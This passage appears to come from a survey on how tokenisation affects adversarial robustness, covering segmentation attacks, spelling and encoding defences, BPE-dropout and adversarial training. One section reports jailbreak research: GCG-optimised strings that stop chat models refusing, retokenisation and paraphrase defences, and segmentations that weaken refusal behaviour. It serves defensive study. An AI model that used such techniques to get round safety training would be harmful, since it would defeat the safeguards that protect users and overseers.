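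Saving the full token list makes such defects easier to find. *AdversariaLLM* stores the tokens that the model receives at every step, including those from the template. The saved tokens also show when a template has changed the input without anyone editing it, for example by inserting the current date.

The saved token list has to be the one the target model receives as input. If a language model writes the altered texts, the tokens it outputs can differ from that list. When Chatzi and colleagues repeatedly asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to translate the same sentence into German, it produced one identical translation as 26 tokens in one run and 28 in another. The tokeniser would return at most one of those lists for that text.

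A robustness report on a subword model should include, or make available:

- the exact original and altered strings, with spaces, capitals and line breaks intact;
- the model and tokeniser versions, and any lower-casing or other tidying before encoding;
- the full template and fixed text around each example, with any automatic date set to a constant;
- the token list that the attack program used and the full list that the model received;
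- which validity check the program applied, at what stage, and whether it covered the attack's text alone or the entire input;
- how many candidates the check rejected, out of how many, and whether any error rate is per token, per word or per text;
- the limit on draws or retries for each text;
- accuracy under attack on the re-encoded text, alongside the result for the attack program's own tokens on the same examples;
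- any results that predate a correction to the template, tokeniser or filter.

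## Deciding whether an attacker can choose the tokens

A round-trip check is relevant only if the attacker's input passes through a tokeniser before it reaches the model. If a deployed system accepts only text, nobody can send it the token sequence [jui, cy], so a wrong label for that sequence in an experiment is not an attack on the system. If the system accepts token numbers, or the attacker can run the model from its weights, [jui, cy] is a valid input. Evaluators therefore have to state which kind of access they assume.

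Let $E$ be the set of strings the attacker may use, such as all rewordings of a review that keep its meaning. With text access, the attacker needs a string $s'$ for which

$$s' \in E \quad \text{and} \quad f(\text{encode}(s')) \neq y$$

With token access, the attacker needs a token sequence $t$ for which

$$\text{decode}(t) \in E \quad \text{and} \quad f(t) \neq y$$

If the tokeniser is exact, any attack that works with text access also works with token access, because the attacker can submit encode($s'$) directly. The reverse does not hold, because token access also allows attacks that change the tokens but not the text. If $E$ contains only the word "juicy", the attacker has one possible input with text access and seven with token access.

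### What each interface accepts

| Interface | What the attacker controls | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Chat service | The text of the messages; the provider adds a template and encodes everything | The service returns the wrong label when the attacker sends the message as text |
| Raw text | The whole string | The model mislabels the canonical segmentation of that string |
| Token input | The list of token numbers | The model mislabels the submitted list, and the list decodes to an allowed text |
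| Local weights | Token numbers, and the embeddings too | As for token input, if the target is the attacker's own copy; if the target is someone else's text service, the text has to work there |

Fooling one's own copy of a sentiment classifier harms nobody, so for classifiers, local weights matter mostly as a way to prepare text for another system. The attack then has to work through that system's interface. Local weights also let an attacker feed the model blends of embeddings, like GBDA's, that match no token. Evaluators who assume local weights should state whether they limited the attack to real tokens.

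Whether an attacker can choose the tokens depends on the interface they can reach, which may accept fewer kinds of input than the model's server does. OpenAI's *Embeddings* reference describes an endpoint that accepts either a string or an array of tokens and returns vectors that a classifier can use. If a shop sends its customers' reviews there as strings, the customers control only the text. OpenAI's older completions endpoint also accepts token arrays. OpenAI lists three models for it, all of which were due to shut down on 28 September 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes a training system that sends token numbers straight to the model, but an outsider would normally have no access to that connection.

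An attacker who can read the tokens cannot necessarily choose them. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* announces an option in vLLM, a program for serving language models, that returns the token numbers of both the prompt and the response. A tester can use it to confirm that a text attack reached the model as the expected tokens. OpenAI's public interface does not return token numbers, according to Microsoft's guide to Agent Lightning, a framework for training agents. Microsoft also warns there that identical requests can reach the model as different tokens under different serving programs, so a check under one program does not carry over to another.

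### Ordinary sources of unusual segmentations

Language models sometimes generate non-canonical token sequences, so a model can read one without any attacker. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) gives an example in which a model generated "having" as h and aving, but the tokeniser returned hav and ing when software encoded the same text again as part of a later prompt.

The tokens the model reads on the next turn depend on how the system stores the conversation. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a chat interface that rebuilds the conversation from text and re-encodes it at every turn, which would replace "h" and "aving" with "hav" and "ing". The training system in *ProRL Agent* keeps the sampled token IDs instead, so the model's unusual split stays in its input. A conversation can therefore contain non-canonical tokens that the user did not choose, even if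 the user sends only text.

Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how often models write non-canonical token sequences, which differ from the tokeniser's encoding of the same text. They sampled from four models, taking eight completions for each of 256 prompts, on addition problems and on school maths problems with and without a chat template. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, wrote a non-canonical sequence in 4.1 per cent of its completions on the school maths problems without the template and 5.2 per cent with it. In every other setting the share was 0.4 per cent or less.

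Even these completions were mostly canonical, and re-encoding changed an average of 2.6 tokens in each. Across all settings, at most 0.08 per cent of tokens differed. GBDA's error rate is about 2 per cent per token, or about 25 times as high, although the two studies count errors slightly differently. In 201 of the 274 places where the tokens differed, re-encoding joined pieces that the model had written separately. In another 65 it only moved a boundary, and in 8 it split a token.

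vLLM lists two other causes, which are software that parses a model's tool call and writes it out again, and chat templates that differ between programs. Both usually change the text as well. Dong and Qin built 15 such cases, and the text stayed the same in only two of them, neither of which changed the tokens. A tester should treat these as edits to the string. Joins between a model's text and a tool's output rarely caused trouble. Encoding the two together instead of separately changed the tokens at 19 of 8,564 joins, each time because an equals sign merged with a decimal point or minus sign after it.

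Developers can also change the tokeniser after training, for example by removing rarely used tokens to save computation or replacing the tokeniser to suit a new language (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026, *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*). The model then receives ordinary typed text in pieces that differ from those it saw in training. Because typed text produces these sequences, an attacker with text access can use them.

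### Encoders that share a vocabulary

The same thing happens if a deployment keeps the vocabulary but changes the rule for splitting words into tokens. Sawada and Goyal note that BPE has no single agreed encoding procedure. They tested the longest-prefix rule and the search for the fewest tokens, neither of which uses the merge list.

On the toy vocabulary, an encoder that searches for the fewest tokens produces [jui, cy], as a Unigram tokeniser can. [juic, y] has the same number of tokens, but Sawada and Goyal's code breaks ties by keeping the segmentation it reaches first, which here is [jui, cy]. A tester therefore needs to know which encoder the target system runs, because the vocabulary file alone does not determine which token sequences an attacker can produce.

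Sawada and Goyal applied these encoders to the prompts of Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, which was trained on text tokenised with standard merges. For comparison, they also shuffled the merge list and cut words into single characters. The distance column gives the edit distance from the standard token list, where 0 means identical. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation, out of 100. MAUVE measures how closely generated text resembles human writing, and its best score is 1.

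| Encoder | Distance | Science questions (ARC), % | Academic questions (MMLU), % | Czech to English, BLEU | Continuing an article, MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard merges | 0 | 86.9 | 65.6 | 18.4 | 0.904 |
| Longest prefix | 0.165 | 90.3 | 70.5 | 12.8 | 0.985 |
| Fewest tokens | 0.139 | 86.3 | 67.8 | 13.0 | 0.927 |
| Shuffled merges | 0.959 | 85.3 | 61.7 | 3.5 | 0.245 |
| Single characters | 0.964 | 86.0 | 62.4 | 5.2 | 0.399 |

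The two compact encoders did little harm except in translation. The longest-prefix rule raised scores on three tasks, which is surprising for a model trained on other segmentations, but a result from one model is not enough to rely on. Shuffling the merges changed nearly every token and lowered the ARC score by only 1.6 points, but it ruined the model's ability to continue an article. A tester who looked only at multiple-choice accuracy would have missed most of the damage.

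### How models cope with random segmentations

Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 mostly English benchmarks. They fed each model token lists directly, so they could change the segmentation without changing the text. For each benchmark they computed retention, which is the score under the new segmentation divided by the score under the ordinary one.

| Model | Retention, random segmentation | Retention, character-level segmentation |
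|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The often-quoted figures of 93.4 and 90.8 per cent are for the best of the three models. Random segmentation still hurt that model on some tests. For example, its accuracy on Winograd, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, fell from 72.4 to 55.6 per cent.

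Retention also overstates how much ability a model keeps on multiple-choice questions, because guessing earns points. COPA offers two answers, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Under character-level segmentation, OLMo-2's score on COPA fell from 93.8 to 60.2 per cent, which is 64 per cent retention. But the model kept only 10.2 of its original 43.8 points above guessing, or 23 per cent. The same correction applies to a sentiment classifier with two labels.

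Zheng and colleagues produced their random segmentations by splitting canonical tokens, so all of them were finer than the canonical one. For "juicy", this method allows [jui, c, y], [j, ui, c, y] and [j, u, i, c, y]. It excludes [jui, cy] and the two others that contain cy, because cy crosses the boundary between the canonical tokens juic and y. The results therefore cover only some of the sequences that an attacker with token access could choose.

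The tolerance also depends on whether the model has been instruction-tuned. Zheng and colleagues gave character-level prompts to versions of OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1 without instruction tuning, and both wrote nonsense such as "I aam glade tio hear". Yet the untuned Llama could repeat a re-segmented word correctly 90.8 per cent of the time, almost as often as the tuned one at 92.0. Neither could reliably tell a real misspelling from a correctly spelt word in unusual pieces. Zheng and colleagues suggest that both models understand the word but take it for a typo, and that the untuned model then imitates the supposed typos while the tuned one answers normally. This may also explain why Sawada and Goyal's model did so badly at continuing an article, since a model doing that task is likely to copy the style of its prompt. Neither study tested BERT-style classifiers, so the high retention figures may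 not apply to them.

### Results in 27 languages

Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the test in 27 languages on six tasks covering maths, reading comprehension and multiple-choice questions. They sampled uniformly from all valid segmentations of each prompt, including those that cross canonical boundaries, and averaged the scores from five random draws. They re-segmented the question and answer choices but not the system prompt or special tokens. The losses below are relative to each model's ordinary score.

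| Model | Ordinary score | Loss, random segmentation | Loss, character-level segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.7 | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 74.4 | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Zheng and colleagues tested the same Llama model and found an average loss of 12.3 per cent, about half the loss here. The languages probably account for part of the difference, but the tasks and sampling method also changed.

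The most affected task varied from model to model. Qwen's largest loss under random segmentation was 19.9 per cent, on maths problems, where Gemma lost only 7.9 per cent. Gemma's largest loss was 14.7 per cent, on answering questions from a passage.

To test whether longer inputs caused the losses, Ghosh and Jyothi reran the science questions with segmentations at most 5 per cent longer than the canonical one. Accuracy still fell from 78.9 to 71.1 per cent in Hungarian and from 78.3 to 73.0 in Arabic. In English it fell by only 0.1 points, and in French it rose slightly. Length therefore can't explain the losses in Hungarian and Arabic. The near-zero effect in English is harder to interpret, because a segmentation of almost the same length may also keep more of the canonical tokens.

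A small drop in score does not always mean that a model is robust. Ghosh and Jyothi left several Indian languages out of the main comparison because Qwen's tokeniser already splits them into almost single characters. A typical Gujarati sentence has only about 13 valid segmentations under Qwen's tokeniser, against roughly $10^{60}$ under Gemma's. On Gujarati science questions, random segmentation lowered Qwen's score by 1.7 points and Gemma's by 4.2, but Qwen's input had hardly changed.

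### Random and worst-case segmentation

All these results describe a typical segmentation. An attacker with token access can look for the worst one. If $S(x)$ is the set of segmentations the attacker may submit for a text $x$ with label $y$, the two kinds of accuracy are

$$\text{average-case} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{t \in S(x)} \big[\, f(t) = y \,\big]$$

$$\text{worst-case} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \min_{t \in S(x)} \big[\, f(t) = y \,\big]$$

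where the bracket is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the second line, one bad segmentation is enough to lose the whole text.

Suppose two models each average 90 per cent accuracy under random segmentation. The first mislabels a tenth of the texts however they are segmented and never fails on the rest, so its worst-case accuracy is also 90 per cent. The second mislabels every text under a tenth of that text's segmentations, so its worst-case accuracy is zero, but published averages can't distinguish it from the first.

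Real models have some of the second model's weakness. Jain and colleagues gave OLMo-2 7B the same programming problems in different segmentations, and it solved some problems under one segmentation but failed them under another. They used this variation to find correct answers, but it also means that a model that usually succeeds can still fail under some segmentations.

Adversarially chosen segmentation can reduce accuracy far more than random segmentation. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small Llama model's accuracy on questions about the letters in words fell from 94.0 per cent to 64.2 per cent under random segmentation and to 6.1 per cent under adversarially chosen segmentation. These questions depend on spelling, so a news classifier might lose less accuracy. Ghosh and Jyothi note that adversarially chosen segmentations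 can also weaken a model's safety behaviour.

Testing every segmentation is impossible for all but the shortest texts. If each of 43 tokens could be left whole or split in just one way, there would be $2^{43}$ combinations, or about 8.8 trillion. A tester can instead sample segmentations at random and record the share of texts that the model labels correctly under *every* sampled segmentation. That share is at least as high as the worst-case accuracy on those texts, because the sample may miss a harmful segmentation. It falls towards the worst case as the sample grows, whereas average accuracy across segmentations does not.

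If a service accepts only text, $S(x)$ contains a single sequence, so the average and the worst case are equal. The attacker then has to change the string, so the relevant worst case is over edited texts, each in its canonical segmentation.

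## Defending by changing the text or its segmentation at input

Whoever runs a text service controls every step between the attacker's string and the model. They can correct the spelling before encoding, split the text into tokens at random, or look for suspiciously rare words. The main tests of these defences, published between 2019 and 2023, used BERT-era classifiers and early chat models, so the results describe older models. The results also depend on whether the attacker knew about the defence, because an attack built for an undefended model may fail against a defended one even when a slightly different attack would work.

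### Correcting the spelling

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton put a word-recognition model in front of the classifier. This recogniser predicts the intended word at each position, and the classifier receives only those predictions. The recogniser represents a word by its first letter, its last letter and the counts of the letters in between, regardless of order, so "juicy" and "juciy" have the same representation. On the toy merges, an undefended classifier would receive "juciy" as five single letters, but with the recogniser it receives [juic, y] if the predicted word is "juicy".

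Inserting or deleting a letter changes the representation, so the recogniser must infer the word from the remaining letters and the rest of the sentence. Its vocabulary is 10,000 words. For words outside it, Pruthi and colleagues tried passing the original string through, substituting the neutral word "a", and using a second recogniser with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words.

Their attack looked for typos that fooled the recogniser and classifier together. It edited only the inner letters of words with at least four letters. The table gives BERT's accuracy (%) on film-review sentences.

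| Defence | No attack | One letter edited | Two letters edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| After the Deadline, an ordinary spell checker | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Recogniser, unknown words passed through | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Recogniser, second model for unknown words | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Recogniser, unknown words become "a" | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

The neutral word protected BERT best, although it left more words wrong than the second model did (10.6 against 6.9 per cent). Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a measure they call sensitivity:

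$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{distinct inputs the classifier receives}}{\text{misspellings tried}}$$

For a subword classifier, 100 misspellings produced about 30 distinct inputs when unknown words passed through, 15 with the second model and 11 with the neutral word. Having fewer distinct inputs gives an attacker fewer chances to find one that works.

The neutral word lowered clean accuracy by 2 points on film reviews. On paraphrase detection, the drop was 5 points because the recogniser altered some correctly spelt names.

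### Giving many typos the same code

In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) attacked the recogniser with up to one typo in every word, instead of one or two per sentence. Accuracy on film reviews fell from 89.6 to 53.2 per cent. Their own defence replaces the recogniser's predictions with a fixed lookup table.

To build the table, they take 100,000 common words and link any two that share a possible typo. "At" and "aunt" are linked because "aut" is one edit away from both. They group linked words into clusters and replace each word with the most frequent member of its cluster before BERT's tokeniser runs. They treat a string outside the list as the most common word it could be a typo of, or replace it with BERT's mask marker if there is no such word. They then fine-tune BERT on text encoded this way.

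Following every link makes the clusters too broad. "At" and "about" share no typo, but they end up together because each shares one with "abet". A second version keeps some linked words apart, which preserves more meaning but lets some typos change the code.

The lookup makes an exact guarantee possible because it reduces the many misspelt versions of a sentence to very few encodings. Under Jones and colleagues' rules, "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 misspelt versions, and an average film-review sentence has about $10^{97}$. Yet for 66 per cent of the film reviews, every permitted version has the same encoding, even with the narrower clusters. A program can therefore run the classifier on every encoding the permitted typos can produce, and compute worst-case accuracy exactly.

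| System | Film reviews, clean | Film reviews, attacked | Six tasks, clean | Six tasks, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.8 | 8.7 | 86.2 | 6.6 |
| Recogniser and BERT | 89.6 | 53.2 | 78.2 | 35.3 |
| Robust encodings, broad clusters | 80.6 | 80.1 | 72.7 | 70.0 |
| Robust encodings, narrower clusters | 83.1 | 80.7 | 76.1 | 71.3 |

The figures under attack for the encodings are exact worst cases. The figures for the other two systems come from a limited search, so their true worst cases are probably lower.

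The price is about 10 points of clean accuracy. Whether that is worth paying depends on the share $a$ of inputs that an attacker has altered. On the six-task averages, plain BERT and the narrower clusters break even when

$$86.2(1-a) + 6.6a = 76.1(1-a) + 71.3a$$

which gives $a \approx 0.135$. If fewer than about one input in eight comes from an attacker, plain BERT gets more answers right overall. An operator may still prefer the encodings if mistakes on attacked texts do more damage than ordinary ones.

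### Edits outside the rules

Both spelling defences were designed for an attacker who leaves the first and last letters of a word alone, edits each word at most once and uses only lower-case letters. Pruthi and colleagues also exclude typos in words of fewer than four letters, while Jones and colleagues allow them. Abad Rocamora and colleagues dropped these rules in 2024. Their attack, Charmer, tries single-character edits at the most sensitive positions and keeps the most damaging one. The table gives its success rate on film-review sentences.

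| What the attacker may do | Recogniser | Robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| Follow every rule | 70.3 | 1.0 |
| Also edit short words | 74.6 | 1.0 |
| Also edit a word twice | 74.1 | 5.5 |
| Also edit last letters | 93.9 | 71.7 |
| Also edit first letters | 98.6 | 88.9 |
| Also use other characters | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| Ignore every rule | 100 | 100 |

The guarantee held for the edits it covers, but an attacker who knows the rules can use other edits. For example, adding a space turns "juicy" into "jui cy", which both defences process as two separate words. Without the rules, the recogniser offered no protection against Charmer, which needed an average of 1.28 character edits to fool the recogniser and BERT together and 1.47 to fool BERT alone.

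Some of these successes may be invalid, since changing a first letter can produce a different word. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used an automatic similarity score to check whether meaning was preserved, and it averaged about 0.9. Excluding invalid examples could lower the 100 per cent success rate somewhat, but they are unlikely to explain the whole rise from 1 per cent.

### How BPE-dropout cuts a word

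A milder defence keeps the text and changes only its segmentation, in the hope that an attack tuned to one token sequence will fail on another. The usual tool is BPE-dropout. Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita designed it in *BPE-Dropout* (2019) for training translation models, with ordinary BPE at inference. At each step, the tokeniser lists the merges that could apply, drops each one with probability $p$ and applies the highest-ranked merge that remains, stopping when none does. Setting $p$ to 0 gives ordinary BPE, and setting it to 1 gives single characters.

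Suppose merges 1 and 2 have turned "juicy" into jui, c and y. Merges 3 and 4 could now apply. If the tokeniser drops merge 3 and keeps merge 4, it joins c to y and returns [jui, cy], which the ordinary tokeniser never produces. Other routes lead to the same result, because a merge dropped at one step can still apply at a later one. Adding up all the routes gives the probability of each segmentation:

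| Segmentation | Probability | At $p = 0.1$ | At $p = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| [juic, y] | $(1-p)^3$ | 72.9% | 21.6% |
| [jui, cy] | $3p(1-p)^3$ | 21.9% | 25.9% |
| [j, ui, cy] | $2p^2(1-p)^2$ | 1.6% | 11.5% |
| [jui, c, y] | $p^2(1-p)^2$ | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| [j, ui, c, y] | $p^2(1-p)$ | 0.9% | 9.6% |
| [j, u, i, cy] | $p^2(1-p)$ | 0.9% | 9.6% |
| [j, u, i, c, y] | $p^2$ | 1.0% | 16.0% |

At a dropout rate of 0.4, [jui, cy] is more likely than the canonical segmentation.

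*MaxMatch-Dropout* (2022) describes a counterpart to merge dropout for BERT's WordPiece tokeniser, which has no merges to drop. The method drops vocabulary entries at random during matching. If it drops "juic", the longest match at the start of "juicy" is "jui", and "cy" follows.

With random segmentation, the same text can also get different labels on different tries. If a text fools the model on one draw in five, an attacker who submits it five times succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67 per cent. A robustness test of this defence must therefore state how many times the attacker may submit a text.

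### Retokenising prompts

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) applied BPE-dropout to prompts for three chat models (Vicuna, Guanaco and Falcon). They measured how often each model complied with requests it should refuse, with and without a 20-token string that GCG had optimised to prevent refusals. They tried dropout rates of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and averaged the results over four runs. A rate of 0.4 worked best for Vicuna and Guanaco. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the attack string's own contribution in percentage points.

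| Model | Dropout rate | Complied, with attack string | Complied, without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 0 | 79% | 6% | 73 |
| Vicuna | 0.4 | 52% | 11% | 41 |
| Guanaco | 0 | 95% | 31% | 64 |
| Guanaco | 0.4 | 52% | 33% | 19 |
| Falcon | 0 | 70% | 78% | −8 |
| Falcon | 0.4 | 78% | 73% | 5 |

Dropout weakened the attack on Vicuna and Guanaco but did not stop it. Falcon is a poor test of the defence because it complied with most requests even without the attack string.

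The column without the attack string shows that dropout alone raised Vicuna's compliance from 6 to 11 per cent, so the defence itself undid some refusals. Jain and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches a model to refuse properly tokenised requests and carries over poorly to other segmentations. The more recent *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* supports this. It reports that adversarially chosen segmentations weaken a model's internal signal for refusal, but damage its signal for the topic no more than random segmentations of the same length do. Dropout picks segmentations at random, so its effect should be milder.

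Jain and colleagues used AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model, to test how much dropout worsened answers to ordinary prompts. At a dropout rate of 0.4, Vicuna's win rate fell from 54.4 to 47.6 per cent and Guanaco's from 53.2 to 48.9.

Newer models show a similar loss of performance. Zheng and colleagues had the judge compare each model's answers under random segmentation with its ordinary answers, where a win rate of 50 per cent would mean no effect. Qwen-2.5 scored 46.3, Llama-3.1 44.3 and OLMo-2 47.9. They also ran BPE-dropout at rates from 0.1 to 0.9 and found that performance generally fell as the token count grew. The loss may also differ between languages, since Ghosh and Jyothi found that models tolerate other segmentations better in some languages than in others.

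The effects of individual splits vary widely around these averages. The 2026 retokenisation paper tested 526 ways of splitting a single token in 20 sentences and measured how each changed the probability that OLMo-2 7B gave to a chosen continuation. The median split lowered that probability by about 10 per cent, and the worst divided it by about 56, while 39 per cent of splits raised it. A defence that splits many tokens at random will occasionally use one of the harmful splits.

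Jain and colleagues also tried an attack aimed at the defence, using a string of single characters separated by spaces, which dropout cannot break up further. Under dropout, its success rate was 11 per cent on Vicuna, no higher than with no attack string, and 50 per cent on Guanaco, close to the original attack's 52. But they built this string with dropout off. The test therefore does not show how well the defence would hold against a better-informed attacker, who would search with dropout on and keep only strings that work across many random segmentations. Later papers still used retokenisation as a comparison method, including *SafeBehavior* (2025) and *LightDefense* (2025).

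Paraphrasing the prompt worked better than changing how it was split into tokens in the 2023 test. When ChatGPT paraphrased each prompt, Vicuna's compliance under attack fell from 79 to 5 per cent, the same rate as without an attack. Paraphrasing also lowered the AlpacaEval score by about 10 per cent. An informed attacker can counter this defence too. With full access to a different paraphrasing model, Jain and colleagues found a prompt that made the model return a ten-token attack string unchanged.

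### Looking for rare words

Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, try to detect which inputs an attacker has altered, whereas the defences so far alter every input. They found that word-swapping attacks usually replace words with rarer ones. On IMDb film reviews, the words that PWWS removed were about 12 times as common in the training data as their replacements, based on average log frequencies.

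Their detector replaces each rare word in a text $X$ with its most frequent synonym or near neighbour, giving $X'$. If $y$ is now the label that the model predicted for $X$, the detector flags the text when the model's confidence in that label falls by more than a threshold:

$$f(X)_y - f(X')_y > \gamma$$

In one example, PWWS replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous" in a favourable review, and the classifier labelled it negative with 56.3 per cent confidence. After the detector restored both words, the classifier labelled the review positive with 99.9 per cent confidence.

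The table gives percentages for RoBERTa. The genetic attack evolves a population of edited texts and keeps the most damaging.

| Attack and task | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after replacing rare words | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic, IMDb | 47.7 | 80.6 | 81.5 | 9.3 |
| PWWS, IMDb | 41.0 | 75.4 | 76.4 | 9.3 |
| Genetic, SST | 40.8 | 61.7 | 57.0 | 11.4 |
| PWWS, SST | 57.4 | 78.2 | 65.6 | 11.4 |

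Replacing rare words in unaltered texts lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by only 0.2 points on IMDb and 1.8 on SST, so classifying the rewritten text is safer than rejecting every text the detector flags. If 1 per cent of IMDb reviews were PWWS attacks, the detector would catch an average of 0.76 attacks in every 100 reviews and raise 9.2 false alarms, so only about one flag in 13 would be correct.

Subword tokenisers tend to split rare words, so rarer words plausibly break into more tokens. *Broken-Token* (2025) uses the average number of characters per token to detect encoded or enciphered text. With the toy merges, "juicy" averages 2.5 characters per token and "succulent" averages 1. But one rare synonym would barely change the average for a whole review.

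Mozes and colleagues measured word frequency, not token counts, and two of their results suggest that splitting words into subwords is not the main cause. First, the same attacks fooled their two older classifiers, which have whole-word vocabularies. On one of them, PWWS cut IMDb accuracy from 86.0 to 10.2 per cent, and replacing rare words restored it to 70.2. Second, synonyms picked for the damage they did were no rarer on average than synonyms picked at random, so the rarity seems to come from the synonym lists.

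None of the attacks in the table took the detector into account. In a preliminary test, Mozes and colleagues allowed only replacements as frequent as the original words. This made the attacks much weaker because few candidates were left, but Mozes and colleagues give no figures and do not say whether the detector would catch the attacks that still succeed. BERT-Attack might be harder to detect than TextFooler even without this restriction, since Hauser and colleagues found that its replacements were much more common words than TextFooler's.

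Attackers can now also have a language model rewrite the whole text in fluent prose. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) tested two such attacks against GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B on classification tasks including spam and fake-news detection. A perplexity filter set to flag 1 per cent of clean texts missed between 77 and 100 per cent of the adversarial ones, and paraphrasing corrected at most 40 per cent. The paper did not test detectors that depend on rare words, but these would probably perform poorly too if the rewritten texts use common words.

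## Training models to tolerate other segmentations

Splitting prompts at random worsens the answers of a model trained only on canonically tokenised text. Provilkov and colleagues designed BPE-dropout to vary the segmentation during training instead. The model might receive "juicy" as [juic, y] in one pass over the data and as [jui, cy] in the next, with the same correct label both times. After training, the service can go back to the ordinary tokeniser, so running the model takes no extra compute.

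Such training could help a model handle altered segmentations of an unchanged text, which an attacker who can submit token numbers can produce. It may also help when the attacker can only edit the text, because a typo breaks a word into fragments and the model was trained on fragments. But a misspelling also changes the letters, so a model that resists the first attack may not resist the second.

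### Training on the most damaging segmentation

Early work of this kind was on translation. A method called subword regularisation draws segmentations at random according to a Unigram tokeniser's probabilities. Park, Sung and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Subword Regularization for Robust Neural Machine Translation*, object that this favours pieces that are common in the training data, whereas typos and unseen words tend to produce uncommon ones. Their method looks for the segmentations that most increase the translation loss. For a sentence $X$ and its translation $Y$, the goal is

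$$\hat{x}, \hat{y} = \underset{x \in \Omega(X),\; y \in \Omega(Y)}{\arg\max}\; \ell(x, y; \theta)$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of possible segmentations, $\ell$ is the loss and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights.

There are too many combinations to try, so the program picks words at random and chooses a new segmentation for each one separately. It uses the same gradient estimate as a white-box word swap. Because two segmentations of a word can have different numbers of pieces, Park and colleagues average the embeddings of a word's pieces into $e(s)$ and average their gradients into $g$. If $\tilde{s}$ is the ordinary segmentation of a word $w$, the program chooses

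$$\hat{s} = \underset{s \in \Omega(w)}{\arg\max}\; g^\top \left[ e(s) - e(\tilde{s}) \right]$$

Suppose the embeddings of juic and y average (1, 1), their gradients average (2, −1), and the embeddings of jui and cy average (2, 1). The estimated increase in loss from switching to [jui, cy] is then +2. (The real program first scales the vectors to a standard length.) The estimate is rough because the model never receives these averages as input. Errors matter less here than in an attack, because at worst the model trains on an easier segmentation than intended.

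The table gives French-to-English translation scores in BLEU, with random dropped, replaced and inserted letters.

| Segmentations in training | No typos | Typos in 10% of words | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per word | 37.9 | 30.7 | 20.3 | 11.4 |
| Random | 38.1 | 33.2 | 23.3 | 14.7 |
| High-loss | 38.5 | 34.8 | 28.7 | 21.8 |

With typos in half the words, the model trained on high-loss segmentations kept 57 per cent of its score on clean text, while the ordinary model kept 30 per cent. Translation of clean text also improved, most of all from Czech to English, where the score rose from 28.9 to 32.1. In one example, a typo turned "fenêtres", French for "windows", into "fenêpres". The ordinary model translated it as "chicks", and the new model translated it as "windows".

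The method therefore helps with edited strings, at least when the edits are random. An attacker who chose the typos could do more damage. The training also targets altered segmentations of unchanged text, but these translation scores do not measure protection against those.

### Which segmentations to sample

Steger and colleagues tested that second kind of protection directly. They fine-tuned models using several schemes for sampling segmentations, then attacked them by changing the segmentation but not the text. On the toy vocabulary, the schemes differ as follows.

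| Scheme | How it chooses | What it can make of "juicy" |
|---|---|---|
| StochasTok | Picks a token at random, splits it into two vocabulary entries, and repeats | [jui, c, y], [j, ui, c, y], [j, u, i, c, y] |
| StochasTok-uni | Decides how often to split each token, then picks evenly among all ways of doing so | The same three |
| Uniform-k | Picks evenly among all segmentations of the whole text with $k$ new tokens | All six non-canonical segmentations, two for each $k$ from 2 to 4 |
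| Uniform | Picks evenly among all segmentations | All six |

The first two schemes never produce [jui, cy], because cy crosses the boundary between the canonical tokens juic and y. They differ on longer words. StochasTok splits one token into two at each step, so it can only split "revolution" into re, vol and ution if revol or volution is also a token. StochasTok-uni doesn't have this restriction.

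The main tests used two sets of spelling questions. Language Game has multiple-choice questions, such as which of four words ends in "o", and CUTE has tasks such as spelling out a word or deleting a letter from it. Most of the fine-tuning results are for Llama-3.2 1B, with parts of the experiment repeated on GPT-2 XL, Qwen3 0.6B, Gemma 3 1B and a 50-million-parameter model trained from scratch.

The next table shows Llama's percentage accuracy on Language Game. The three varied schemes added about one split for every ten tokens during training.

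| Fine-tuning | Canonical segmentation | Random segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.0 | 64.2 |
| StochasTok | 94.8 | 83.1 |
| StochasTok-uni | 94.8 | 86.0 |
| Uniform-k | 93.8 | 89.0 |

With one split for every two tokens, all three schemes lost less than a percentage point of accuracy under random segmentation. Under adversarially chosen segmentation, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to 6.1 per cent and the Uniform-k model's to 69.6 per cent. The attacker could still make the Uniform-k model fail on about a quarter of the questions it would otherwise get right.

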